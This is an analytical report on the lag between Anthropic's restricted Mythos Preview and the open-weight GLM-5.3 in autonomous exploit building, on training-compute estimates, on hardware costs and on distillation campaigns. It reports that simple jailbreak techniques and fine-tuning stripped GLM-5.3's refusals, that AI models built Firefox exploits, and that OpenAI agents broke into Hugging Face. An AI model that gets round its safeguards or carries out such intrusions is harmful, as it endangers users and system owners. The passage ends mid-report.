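Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. To keep the model's hacking abilities from attackers, the company withheld it from commercial release and gave it to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). Less than five months later, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits in Anthropic's own tests.

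### Why Anthropic held the model back

Anthropic considered Mythos Preview the first AI model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 22 May, argued that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such a model, and predicted that many companies would soon develop equally capable ones. The restriction could therefore only delay attackers' access to such models, and Anthropic planned to sell models of this class once it had better safeguards.

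In early April, Anthropic gave the model to about 50 organisations that build and maintain software much of the internet depends on. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations. According to SecureWorld's *Alert*, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version for the public with safeguards, on 9 June, and then received an order to disable it. Customers were using it again by August.

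Anthropic's restriction would have achieved very little if OpenAI had published the weights of its own models. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after the Mythos announcement. Like Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 could take over AISI's simulated company network, but it was weaker at building exploits. By late June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that a specialised OpenAI model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, outperformed Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 on key benchmarks.

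### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that it has the same 700-billion-parameter base as June's GLM-5.2, and that Z.ai attributed all the improvement to further training. Z.ai called the model's hacking skills "emergent" in its announcement, which usually describes abilities nobody trained for. But Axios reported that Z.ai had trained the model to find vulnerabilities by having it practise cyber tasks.

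Selected security partners tested the model during the two-week delay. Z.ai said it had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary restrictions with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register to use the models best at exploits. Z.ai acknowledged it could not control how people changed or used the model once the weights were public.

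Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that Z.ai presented the launch as a challenge to restricted access, arguing that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too. An incident in July gives this argument some support. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate because safeguards had stopped American models from helping. Glasswing helped the defenders on Anthropic's list, but defenders not on the list could face the same refusals as attackers.

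Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for free-software maintainers. It claims that its models have found 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, including more than 1,000 that it rates high or critical.

### A window of 143 days

Z.ai's two weeks ended on 28 August. The Italian site noze's *GLM-5.3*, a follow-up to its August coverage, confirms that anyone can now download the weights. If GLM-5.3 counts as matching Mythos Preview, catching up took 143 days, or 4.7 months. The table breaks down this period.

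| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | 0 |
| 22 May | Anthropic reports Glasswing's first results | 45 |
| 2 June | Anthropic announces about 150 more organisations | 56 |
| 14 August | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 | 129 |
| 28 August | Z.ai's two-week delay ends | 143 |
| 29 September | Anthropic publishes its tests of GLM-5.3 | 175 |

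The delay accounts for 14 of the 143 days. Most Glasswing participants also had much less than 143 days with the model. The 150 organisations that joined in June had at most 87 days before the open model arrived. Everyone outside the programme had to rely on weaker tools or on fixes made by others.

### How closely GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview

Anthropic published its tests in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The results come from Anthropic and Z.ai, which compared GLM-5.3 with different Anthropic models.

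| Test | Tester | GLM-5.3 | Anthropic's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete exploits on ExploitBench, out of 410 attempts | Anthropic | 50 | 56 (Mythos Preview) |
| Full takeover of a program's execution, 100 internal tasks | Anthropic | 4% | 6% (Mythos Preview) |
| CyberGym, on known flaws | Z.ai | 84.5% | 83.8% (Mythos 5) |
| Exploiting known flaws | Z.ai | 54.4% | 78.0% (Mythos 5) |

The two models scored 12 and 14 per cent on ExploitBench. If they were equally good and every attempt were independent, a difference of six or more successes would occur more than half the time. Attempts on the same flaw probably succeed or fail together, which makes the difference even less meaningful. GLM-5.3 was therefore about as good as Mythos Preview on this test.

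Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 completed none of the internal tasks. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* adds that Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also scored zero. The difference between four successes and six is too small to rank GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview. But GLM-5.3 was very probably better than the other open models, because a model with a true success rate of 4 per cent would fail all 100 tasks less than 2 per cent of the time.

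ExploitBench is public, so GLM-5.3's score on it may be inflated. The internal tasks and Anthropic's sessions with unknown flaws provide a partial check. In one of those sessions, GLM-5.3 worked for about a day with less than an hour of supervision from a researcher. It found several new flaws in a browser and combined them into an exploit that could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer. In another session, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two known flaws into a working exploit with 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40 of computing at Z.ai's prices.

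Z.ai's figures show GLM-5.3 far behind on exploits, but they compare it with Mythos 5, a stronger model that Anthropic had by June. Together with Anthropic's figures, they put GLM-5.3 near the level of the April model and below the June one. This fits CAISI's estimate of a four-month lag, and Anthropic said its own findings broadly agreed with CAISI's.

Lee and Barry's estimate of six to seven months allows that GLM-5.3 may not have fully matched Mythos Preview. If it fell just short, open-weight models had still not reached that level on 16 October, when Epoch AI published the estimate, and the lag had already passed 192 days. So the window was 143 days only if a near-tie counts as a match.

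Both companies had commercial reasons to present their results as they did. Anthropic sells closed models, is considering a stock-market listing and has called for regulation, so evidence that a freely available Chinese model is dangerous helps its case. But it had little to gain by admitting that a rival had nearly matched its restricted model. Z.ai wanted to show that its model could compete with the best American ones.

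Z.ai's scores have less outside support than Anthropic's. Reuters noted that nobody had independently verified them. Four days after the launch, noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reported finding no sign of Z.ai's CyberGym score on the benchmark maintainers' leaderboard. noze also points out that CyberGym does not measure the ability to find new flaws. In the paper that introduced the test, human review of 759 program crashes confirmed only 9 new vulnerabilities. Z.ai's near-tie on CyberGym is therefore weak evidence that GLM-5.3 finds unknown flaws as well as Mythos 5 does.

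For attackers, the models differed most in their safeguards. Using simple techniques, Anthropic got GLM-5.3 to cooperate with malicious requests 64 to 100 per cent of the time. The same techniques all failed against its own protected Claude models. Within days of the launch, several developers released versions of GLM-5.3 with weakened refusals. When Anthropic made such a version, the refusal rate on two of three sets of harmful requests fell from above 90 per cent to about 3 and 2 per cent, and the model kept most of its general scientific ability. Z.ai spent two weeks strengthening its controls, but this did little to stop anyone willing to modify the model.

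### What defenders found and fixed

By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Most partners had found hundreds each. Cloudflare, which carries a large part of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 flaws in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

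Anthropic gave no total for how many of the partners' flaws had been fixed, but it published figures for its own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects.

| Stage of Anthropic's open-source scan, 22 May | High or critical flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate of what it had found | 6,202 |
| Checked, mostly by outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
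| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The first two rows include flaws that turned out to be false or less serious, and the 530 reports include some that nobody had checked first. Maintainers had fixed about 14 per cent of the serious flaws reported to them. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, counted flaws of every severity and put the share at 6 per cent, with 97 fixes for 1,596 reports.

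Those counts come from less than a third of the way through the 143 days, so they are weak evidence of how many flaws remained when GLM-5.3 arrived. Anthropic's policy is to give maintainers 90 days before making a flaw public. Every flaw it had reported by 22 May would have passed that deadline by 20 August, eight days before Z.ai's delay ended. Any flaw reported after 30 May would still have been within its 90 days when the delay ended. On 22 May about 4,450 suspected serious flaws still awaited a check. If 62 per cent of them were real and serious, as in the sample already checked, repair had barely begun on nearly 2,800 flaws.

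The delays came mostly from the work people had to do on each report. Someone has to reproduce the flaw, judge how serious it is, write to the maintainer and design a fix. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Companies fixing their own code moved faster. In three weeks, business customers used another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. The window therefore probably helped large companies more than the volunteers who maintain much of the software those companies use.

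Schneier, a security expert, doubts the results. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he complains that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic asked readers to trust figures whose details it would not release. He also rejects the common belief that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Axios likewise reported that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without such models, and that the security firm Aisle claimed to outperform Mythos in several tests.

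If they are right, some of Glasswing's benefit came from the effort and money behind it, and defenders could have gained that part without a restricted model. Attackers could also have found some of the same flaws during the window. Mozilla's tenfold increase suggests that the model did help, although the two scans covered different versions of Firefox and may have involved different amounts of work. The evidence for Mythos Preview's lead in building exploits is stronger because CAISI measured it independently.

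### Firefox six months later

In a study published by Epoch AI, Ament and colleagues tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit Firefox, a browser that Glasswing had helped to secure. According to the Russian report *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), the model used fixes not yet shipped to users to attack six Firefox releases that came out between 17 September and 26 October. Each exploit took it 12 to 48 hours. The exploits could read any file on the computer of someone who visited a malicious web page.

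Firefox was releasing a new version about once a week, so an exploit ready in a day or two could work for several days before the next update reached users. Each exploit cost about $1,000, which a criminal group could easily afford.

All six successes relied on the same unpublished flaw, which the model rediscovered each time and used to escape the browser's sandbox, the barrier that keeps a web page away from the rest of the computer. They therefore do not show how often the model would find another way out. Epoch AI reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October. Mozilla's earlier scan with Mythos Preview had led to fixes for 271 flaws. Unless Mozilla introduced this flaw after version 150, the scan missed it, and an open model could use it a few months later.

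Epoch AI spent about $100,000 trying the same thing on Chrome and failed. The difference suggests that a browser's design and updates can matter as much as the attacker's model, although a stronger model might succeed. Astera's *ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась находить и использовать уязвимости Firefox* adds that the researchers worked in a specially prepared environment, so the Firefox result does not mean that any user could repeat the attack or every version of Firefox is vulnerable.

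In Anthropic's earlier study, *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Mythos Preview built 8 working exploits from 18 Firefox security patches. An N-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's developer already knows about. GLM-5.3's six out of six does not show that it is the better model, because Anthropic counted individual patches and Epoch AI counted whole releases, each of which could contain several useful fixes. Both studies show that a published fix can help an attacker before it protects the user. This particularly affects programmes like Glasswing, because every flaw they find in open-source software leads to another public fix. Epoch AI advises developers to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it to users.

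Chmura predicted in April that attacks on known but unpatched flaws would probably increase over the following months. Epoch AI's experiment shows that an open model makes such attacks cheap, but it did not examine whether criminals were carrying them out.

### Why the next window could be longer or shorter

Anthropic's announcement may have helped competitors catch up sooner. It showed them that an AI model could build complete exploits, which makes it easier to justify spending money on training for that skill. Anthropic had also supported the development of ExploitBench and ExploitGym, two public tests of the skill, and Z.ai reported its results on ExploitBench when it launched GLM-5.3. Keeping such a model secret would give competitors a less clear target, but would also make it harder to recruit 200 organisations to use it.

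The announcement's effect can't be separated from progress that was coming anyway. OpenAI must have trained GPT-5.5 before 7 April, since it released the model 16 days later. Z.ai's commercial work on coding would also have made its models better at hacking without any announcement.

The length of the window also depended heavily on the decisions of one company, Z.ai. At the end of September, the other leading open models still scored zero on Anthropic's internal exploit tasks. If Z.ai had not trained GLM-5.3 for hacking, or had kept the weights private, attackers might have waited considerably longer for an open model with this skill.

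Such a window is also unusually useful against hacking, because defenders can use the restricted model to find the flaws that attackers would exploit, and each fix permanently removes one. A restricted model that could help someone make a pathogen would not give defenders an equivalent list of things to repair, so 143 days might be much less useful there.

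## Training compute and the hardware needed to run open models

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). It measures the lag without relying on benchmarks, so developers cannot shorten the lag by training for a test. It also indicates who can afford to build a model of a given strength. An attacker who downloads the weights avoids the cost of training and needs only the hardware to run the model.

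### How researchers estimate training compute

Epoch AI publishes its working for many models. When a developer has disclosed a model's size and the amount of text it trained on, Epoch uses the formula

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $C$ is the training compute, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens in the training text. Reading a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how the weights should change takes about four more. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training compute was $6 \times 405 \text{ billion} \times 15.6 \text{ trillion} \approx 3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. Many newer models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. For these, $N$ counts only the active parameters. DeepSeek-V2 has 21 billion of them and trained on 8.1 trillion tokens, which gives about $1.0 \times 10^{24}$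 FLOP.

If the developer discloses how long its chips ran, Epoch can instead multiply the chip-hours by the chips' top speed and by the share of that speed they reach in practice. Meta's Llama 3 70B took 6.4 million chip-hours on chips with a top speed of 990 trillion operations per second. Assuming the chips reached 43 per cent of that speed, training took $9.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. That is over 50 per cent more than the formula's estimate of $6.3 \times 10^{24}$, even though both methods are sound and Meta published the inputs to both. Epoch used the geometric mean of the two estimates, $7.9 \times 10^{24}$.

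Closed developers publish much less about training compute. Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 is $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, with a 90 per cent interval from $8.2 \times 10^{24}$ to $4.4 \times 10^{25}$. For Mistral Large, Epoch started from a report that training had cost less than €20 million, then assumed a price of €1.90 per chip-hour and chips running at 30 per cent of top speed. For Zhipu's GLM-4, it guessed the number of parameters and labelled the result "Likely", which here meant it could be wrong by a factor of ten either way. It gives no figure for GPT-4o.

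These estimates cover only the final training run. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, OpenAI's final run for GPT-5 was smaller than the one for GPT-4.5, but the total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably larger. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and was projected to spend about $9 billion in 2025. Comparing final runs therefore understates how much more compute the leading closed developers have.

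### The compute lag in 2024 and in 2026

Epoch's 2024 report on open models compared training compute as well as benchmark scores because, as TIME explained, compute had historically been a good proxy for capability. Open models were then far behind on both. *Almost half of large-scale models have published, downloadable weights* (Cottier, You and Martemianova, June 2024) counted 84 large downloadable models. Most had used between $10^{23}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP, roughly 20 to 200 times less than GPT-4.

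Two open models closed that gap in mid-2024, 15 to 16 months after GPT-4's release. Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, from June, used about $1.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, which is within the uncertainty for GPT-4, and Llama 3.1 405B passed GPT-4's central estimate in July. Llama 3.1 405B was also the first open model to match GPT-4's ECI, after 16 months, so the compute lag and the capability lag were almost identical.

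Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) finds that by April 2026 the gap in training compute between open models and the frontier had grown, though not enormously, while the capability lag had stayed roughly constant. The newsletter treats total compute as the larger issue. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, and OpenAI spent even more.

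### Kimi K2.5 compared with GPT-4 and GPT-5

The table uses estimates from Epoch AI's May 2026 data, except for Llama's compute, which Meta published.

| Model | Release | Weights | Training compute (FLOP) | Confidence in the estimate | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Closed | $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ | Likely | 125.96 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | Open | $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ | Published by Meta | 129.05 |
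| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Closed | $3.3 \times 10^{25}$ | Likely | 142.03 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (update) | May 2025 | Open | $4.0 \times 10^{24}$ | Confident | 142.19 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Closed | $5.0 \times 10^{26}$ | Speculative | 147.43 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | Open | $4.9 \times 10^{24}$ | Confident | 140.79 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Closed | $6.6 \times 10^{25}$ | Speculative | 150.00 |
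| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Open | $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ | Likely | 148.22 |

Kimi K2.5 used a little over a quarter of GPT-4's training compute and scored 22 points higher. It used about an eleventh of GPT-5's estimated training compute and scored less than two points lower.

At release, Kimi K2.5 was 173 days behind closed models in capability, as measured by the ECI. It was much further behind in training compute, because GPT-4, the first closed model to use as much, had come out 1,050 days earlier.

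If the estimate of Kimi's training compute were ten times too low, Kimi would have used more compute than GPT-4. But the estimates for gpt-oss-120b and the updated DeepSeek-R1 are firmer, and both models beat GPT-4 by about 15 points or more. Even if GPT-4 used only $8.2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, the bottom of its interval, DeepSeek-R1 used half as much.

Training compute is also a poor guide to how recent models rank in general. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the updated DeepSeek-R1 have almost the same ECI, though Claude used about eight times as much compute. Grok 4 used about 86 times as much as Kimi K2.5 and scored slightly lower. One reason is that developers learned to train models to reason at length before answering, which raised scores far more per FLOP than most earlier improvements.

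### How fast the compute needed for a capability falls

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. Better methods and data raise it. Researchers usually measure progress by the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed capability falls each year.

Published estimates differ by more than a factor of ten on how fast the training compute needed for a given capability is falling. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that it fell threefold a year between 2012 and 2023, counting only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index* puts the rate at about sixfold a year. That estimate compares frontier models' scores on the index (ECI) with their training compute, and separates the effect of more compute from that of better software.

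A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with AI risk, found much faster progress in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*. The post distinguishes frontier progress, which is how much algorithmic advances would improve the best models for a given growth in compute, from catch-up progress, which is how quickly others can reach an existing capability with less compute than its first developer used. Catch-up can be faster because followers know the goal is achievable and can train on the leader's outputs.

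To measure catch-up, the post combines Epoch's compute estimates with Intelligence Index scores for models from 2023 to 2025. For each of 13 score levels, it finds the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model, then fits a line to the logarithm of their compute over time. On the median line, compute fell by a factor of 16 a year. A weighted average of the lines gave 57, which the post rounds to 60.

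At individual capability levels, the fall in compute ranged from twofold to nearly 30,000-fold per year. For example, Kimi K2.5 reached Grok 4's ECI 202 days later with 86 times less compute, which works out at more than 3,000-fold a year. Most of that is a difference in efficiency between the two developers, so extrapolating it over a year makes no sense.

A critic in the comments argued that the results depended on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which many people think used compute wastefully. The author removed both and got 44 and 16, and the critic withdrew the claim. Other objections still stand. Later models are more likely to have been trained for the benchmarks, and reasoning models shift some of the compute from training to use. The author expected a 20-fold fall in the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200. The critic thought threefold was too low for catch-up and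 forecast about 13-fold for one score level, so their forecasts were closer than the argument suggested.

The rate determines how long a developer with less compute needs to reach a level that a leader has already reached. If the compute required falls by a factor $r$ each year, a developer with $G$ times less compute than the leader used gets there after

$$t = \frac{\ln G}{\ln r} \text{ years}.$$

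The table applies this to a tenfold disadvantage.

| Fall in compute needed per year | Source of the rate | Time to make up a tenfold disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Ho and colleagues, pre-training only | 25 months |
| 6 times | Epoch AI, frontier models | 15 months |
| 16 times | MIRI post, median | 10 months |
| 20 times | MIRI post, author's overall view | 9 months |
| 60 times | MIRI post, weighted average | 7 months |

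The observed catch-up times fit the faster rates better. Kimi K2.6 matched GPT-5 after 256 days. If it used about as much compute as Kimi K2.5, it used an eleventh of GPT-5's, a reduction of about 32-fold a year. But GPT-5's compute is a speculative estimate, and if the true figure were a third as large, the rate would be only about sevenfold. The data support a rate above threefold a year, but it could be closer to 6 or to 60.

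### Why leaders stay ahead while access spreads

Falling costs do not by themselves let followers overtake leaders. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, model this by writing a model's performance as

$$p = f_a(f_h(i)),$$

where $i$ is the money spent on training compute, $f_h$ converts money into operations and $f_a$ converts operations into performance. Cheaper chips improve $f_h$ and better algorithms improve $f_a$. Together they can cut costs dramatically. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

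Any such improvement has what Pilz and colleagues call an access effect and a performance effect. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that developers who spend as much as before get a better model. In the paper's example, a company that spends heavily on training is the first to reach some capability X. After further improvements, a company with a moderate budget can train a model with X, and eventually an individual can. By then the first company has moved well beyond X.

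This fits the record since mid-2024, in which open developers have repeatedly matched older closed models without overtaking the leading ones. *Keeping up with the GPTs* similarly argues that if both sides benefit equally from a new method, a tenfold compute gap remains tenfold, and that the methods most helpful to followers probably do not close the whole gap.

An attacker who needs a particular capability gets it through the access effect, however far ahead the leaders are by then. Defenders can use the leaders' stronger models against such attackers, as in Project Glasswing, but Pilz and colleagues expect this to work less well in fields that favour attackers, such as biotechnology. A strong model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker model helped design.

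Publishing weights makes capabilities spread faster. In an example from Pilz and colleagues, an individual waits until training a model with capability X becomes affordable on a personal budget. If a middle-sized company trains such a model first and publishes its weights, the individual gets X as soon as the company does. They treat this as an exception to their basic model, but it is now the usual way people with small budgets get capable models.

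### Models that fit on one graphics card

To run at full speed, a model has to fit in the memory of the graphics cards (GPUs) it runs on. Its size is the number of parameters times the bytes used to store each one. Many people who run models at home compress each parameter to four bits, or half a byte, and accept some loss of quality. A 40-billion-parameter model then takes about 20 gigabytes, which fits on Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card with 32 gigabytes.

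In August 2025, Somala and Emberson of Epoch AI reported that models of this size match frontier performance within a year or less. Longterm Wiki reproduces their finding as a lag of 6 to 12 months for anyone with a single RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500. Somala and Emberson measured performance on GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, the Intelligence Index and LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). They warned that small open models are more likely to be tuned for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

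The finding still held in early 2026. Epoch AI's May table lists Qwen 3.5 Flash, the hosted version of an Alibaba model with 35 billion parameters, with an ECI of 144.88. It came out on 25 February, about ten months after OpenAI's o3 passed that score on 16 April 2025. The best closed model when Qwen came out, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 156.63. At 15 points a year, that 11.75-point gap also implies a lag of nine to ten months. A compressed copy on a home computer would probably do a little worse than the hosted version.

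Part of the reason is that developers now train small models for longer. By the formula above, a developer with a fixed compute budget can train a large model on less text or a small model on more. A 2022 study, usually called Chinchilla, calculated the ratio of text to model size that gives the best model for a given amount of training compute. Epoch AI found that the amount of training data per active parameter in open models had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022, and that recent models used 20 times more data than the Chinchilla ratio. This wastes some training compute but produces a model that is cheaper to run.

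There are limits to how far models can shrink. When DeepSeek used R1's outputs to train smaller models, the 32-billion-parameter version scored 62 per cent on GPQA Diamond, the 7-billion version 49 per cent and the 1.5-billion version 34 per cent, against 71.5 per cent for R1. The investor Tunguz claims in *Gemma 4 vs GPT-4o* that a free Google model small enough for a phone matched GPT-4o after 23 months. The comparison rests on HumanEval, an old public test of short programming problems, so it is weak evidence that the phone model matches GPT-4o in general.

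### What the largest open models need

The strongest open models are far too big for one graphics card. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 has about 700 billion parameters, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. The table shows how much memory their weights take up at four bits each, alongside a model that fits on a gaming card. Running a model also takes working memory, so the totals are higher.

| Model | Parameters | Memory for the weights | Gaming cards (32 GB each) | Data-centre cards (80 GB each) |
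|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's 35-billion model | 35 billion | 17.5 GB | 1 | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 700 billion | 350 GB | 11 | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 44 | 18 |

Data-centre cards usually come in servers of eight. GLM-5.3 fits on one server and Kimi K3 needs three. At the €1.90 per card-hour that Epoch AI assumed for Mistral's training in early 2024, running GLM-5.3 would cost about €15 an hour, or €365 a day, and running Kimi K3 would cost about €46 an hour, or €1,100 a day. A criminal group that makes money from extortion can afford either.

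Many attackers would not need to rent a whole server, because hosting companies sell access to open models by the token. AISI's attempts on its simulated network cost an estimated $46 each with GLM-5.2. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of running a model at a given level of benchmark performance has dropped by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. If that continues, a year later the same attempt would cost between $5 and $9. A host can see what its customers ask and could refuse to serve them. An attacker could avoid this by renting servers and running a modified copy of the model, but would still need a company willing to rent out the hardware.

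Someone who has a single machine and doesn't want to rent hardware can use a small model that is six to twelve months behind. They can also run a large model slowly from ordinary computer memory, which is cheaper than graphics memory. Mixture-of-experts models make this practical because they use only some of their parameters for each token.

Speed then becomes the main limit. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt on its network, which would take a home machine 58 days at 20 tokens a second. The real time would be much shorter, because most of those tokens are earlier text that the software can store and reuse, but a home machine still could not run many such attacks at once. A patient person could still use such a machine to write an exploit.

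The hardware needed to run open models therefore adds at most a few months of delay for attackers limited to one computer, and almost none for those who can spend a few hundred euros a day.

### What a limit on training compute could deny

An enforceable government ban on publishing the weights of models trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP would have blocked Llama 3.1 405B, which Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* now ranks 162nd of 240 models. It would have allowed the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5.

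A limit of $5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP would have covered Kimi K2.5, if the estimate of its training compute is right, but gpt-oss-120b would have fallen just under it. The limit would also have to keep falling. If the compute needed to match a given model drops sixfold a year, as Epoch estimates, a developer could match Kimi K2.5 a year later with about $10^{24}$ FLOP. If it drops 20-fold, about $3 \times 10^{23}$ would be enough. Dozens of open models had already used that much by June 2024, and nearly all of them were harmless by today's standards, so regulators would have to restrict many weak models to stop a strong one.

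A rule based on pre-training compute also misses capability gains made after pre-training. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends counting only pre-training compute, but acknowledges that later improvements can raise a model's capabilities significantly and recommends thorough tests to reveal them. The tests are necessary because a pre-training limit can't distinguish between models built on the same base. It would have treated Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 alike, although only GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits.

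Compute limits work better against people who would have to train a model themselves. Repeating the final training run for Kimi K2.5 would cost about €10 million on the assumptions Epoch used for Mistral Large, not counting experiments or staff. Few criminals would attempt that, so if nobody published strong weights, the cost of training would keep most of them from having a strong model for years, though states could easily pay it.

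Enforcement would be difficult even against companies. On the same assumptions, about 2,500 data-centre cards could finish Kimi K2.5's training run in three months. Leading American developers will soon have data centres with millions of cards, so inspectors who looked only for the biggest clusters would miss a run that small.

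## Why the lag is short, and what could lengthen it

The leading closed companies spend roughly ten times as much on compute as many of their open competitors, yet open models trailed closed ones by only four or five months on most 2026 estimates. In its April newsletter, Epoch AI considers three ways to keep up with less compute. A developer can invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods, or train its model on the outputs of the leaders' models. None of these would help an attacker if the developer kept its weights private, so the lag is short partly because developers choose to publish their weights.

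### Training on the outputs of closed models

In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many prompts and trains a weaker model to imitate its answers. The developer can also have the strong model grade the weaker one's attempts and use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but distilling a competitor's model is disputed. Distillation is legal, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a November 2026 Reuters report in The Straits Times, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use.

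In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of extracting Claude's abilities through more than 16 million exchanges, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it said the developers had bought access from resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with ordinary requests.

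The table gives Anthropic's counts. The token estimates assume 10,000 tokens per exchange, a figure that Epoch AI takes from the researcher Nathan Lambert.

| Developer | Exchanges | Estimated tokens | Abilities it sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 billion | Reasoning, grading answers, censorship-safe replies to political questions |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34 billion | Agentic reasoning, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
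| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 billion | Agentic coding, use of tools |

Distilling DeepSeek-R1 into smaller models took about 4 billion tokens. By that standard, DeepSeek's alleged distillation of Claude was too small to explain much of the company's progress, while MiniMax's was about 30 times the size needed for a useful result.

Anthropic said it had matched request metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers. Its post describes this evidence but does not reproduce it, and Anthropic used the accusation to argue for chip export controls, which it already supported. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. A closed model can therefore start helping competitors almost as soon as it goes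 on sale.

Moonshot has denied that distillation explains its results, telling China's *National Business Daily* in July that Kimi K3's gains came from original changes to the model's architecture. The same month, China's Commerce Ministry said that the American accusations lacked a factual and legal basis and that American companies also distil Chinese models, according to unwire.hk's *美國 AI 加強反蒸餾 研究：對中國影響比想像中大 研究員指取數據或需試 10 次* (2026).

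By September, Anthropic had linked nearly 200 million exchanges to suspected campaigns by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. This was about 12 times the February total, though better detection may account for some of the increase. OpenAI blamed people associated with Moonshot for part of another campaign but offered no hard evidence, according to *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026).

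How much these campaigns matter is also in dispute. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that the practice is widespread, but the review doesn't establish how much it has narrowed the gap. In one case, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model. They warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

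### How many months distillation might save

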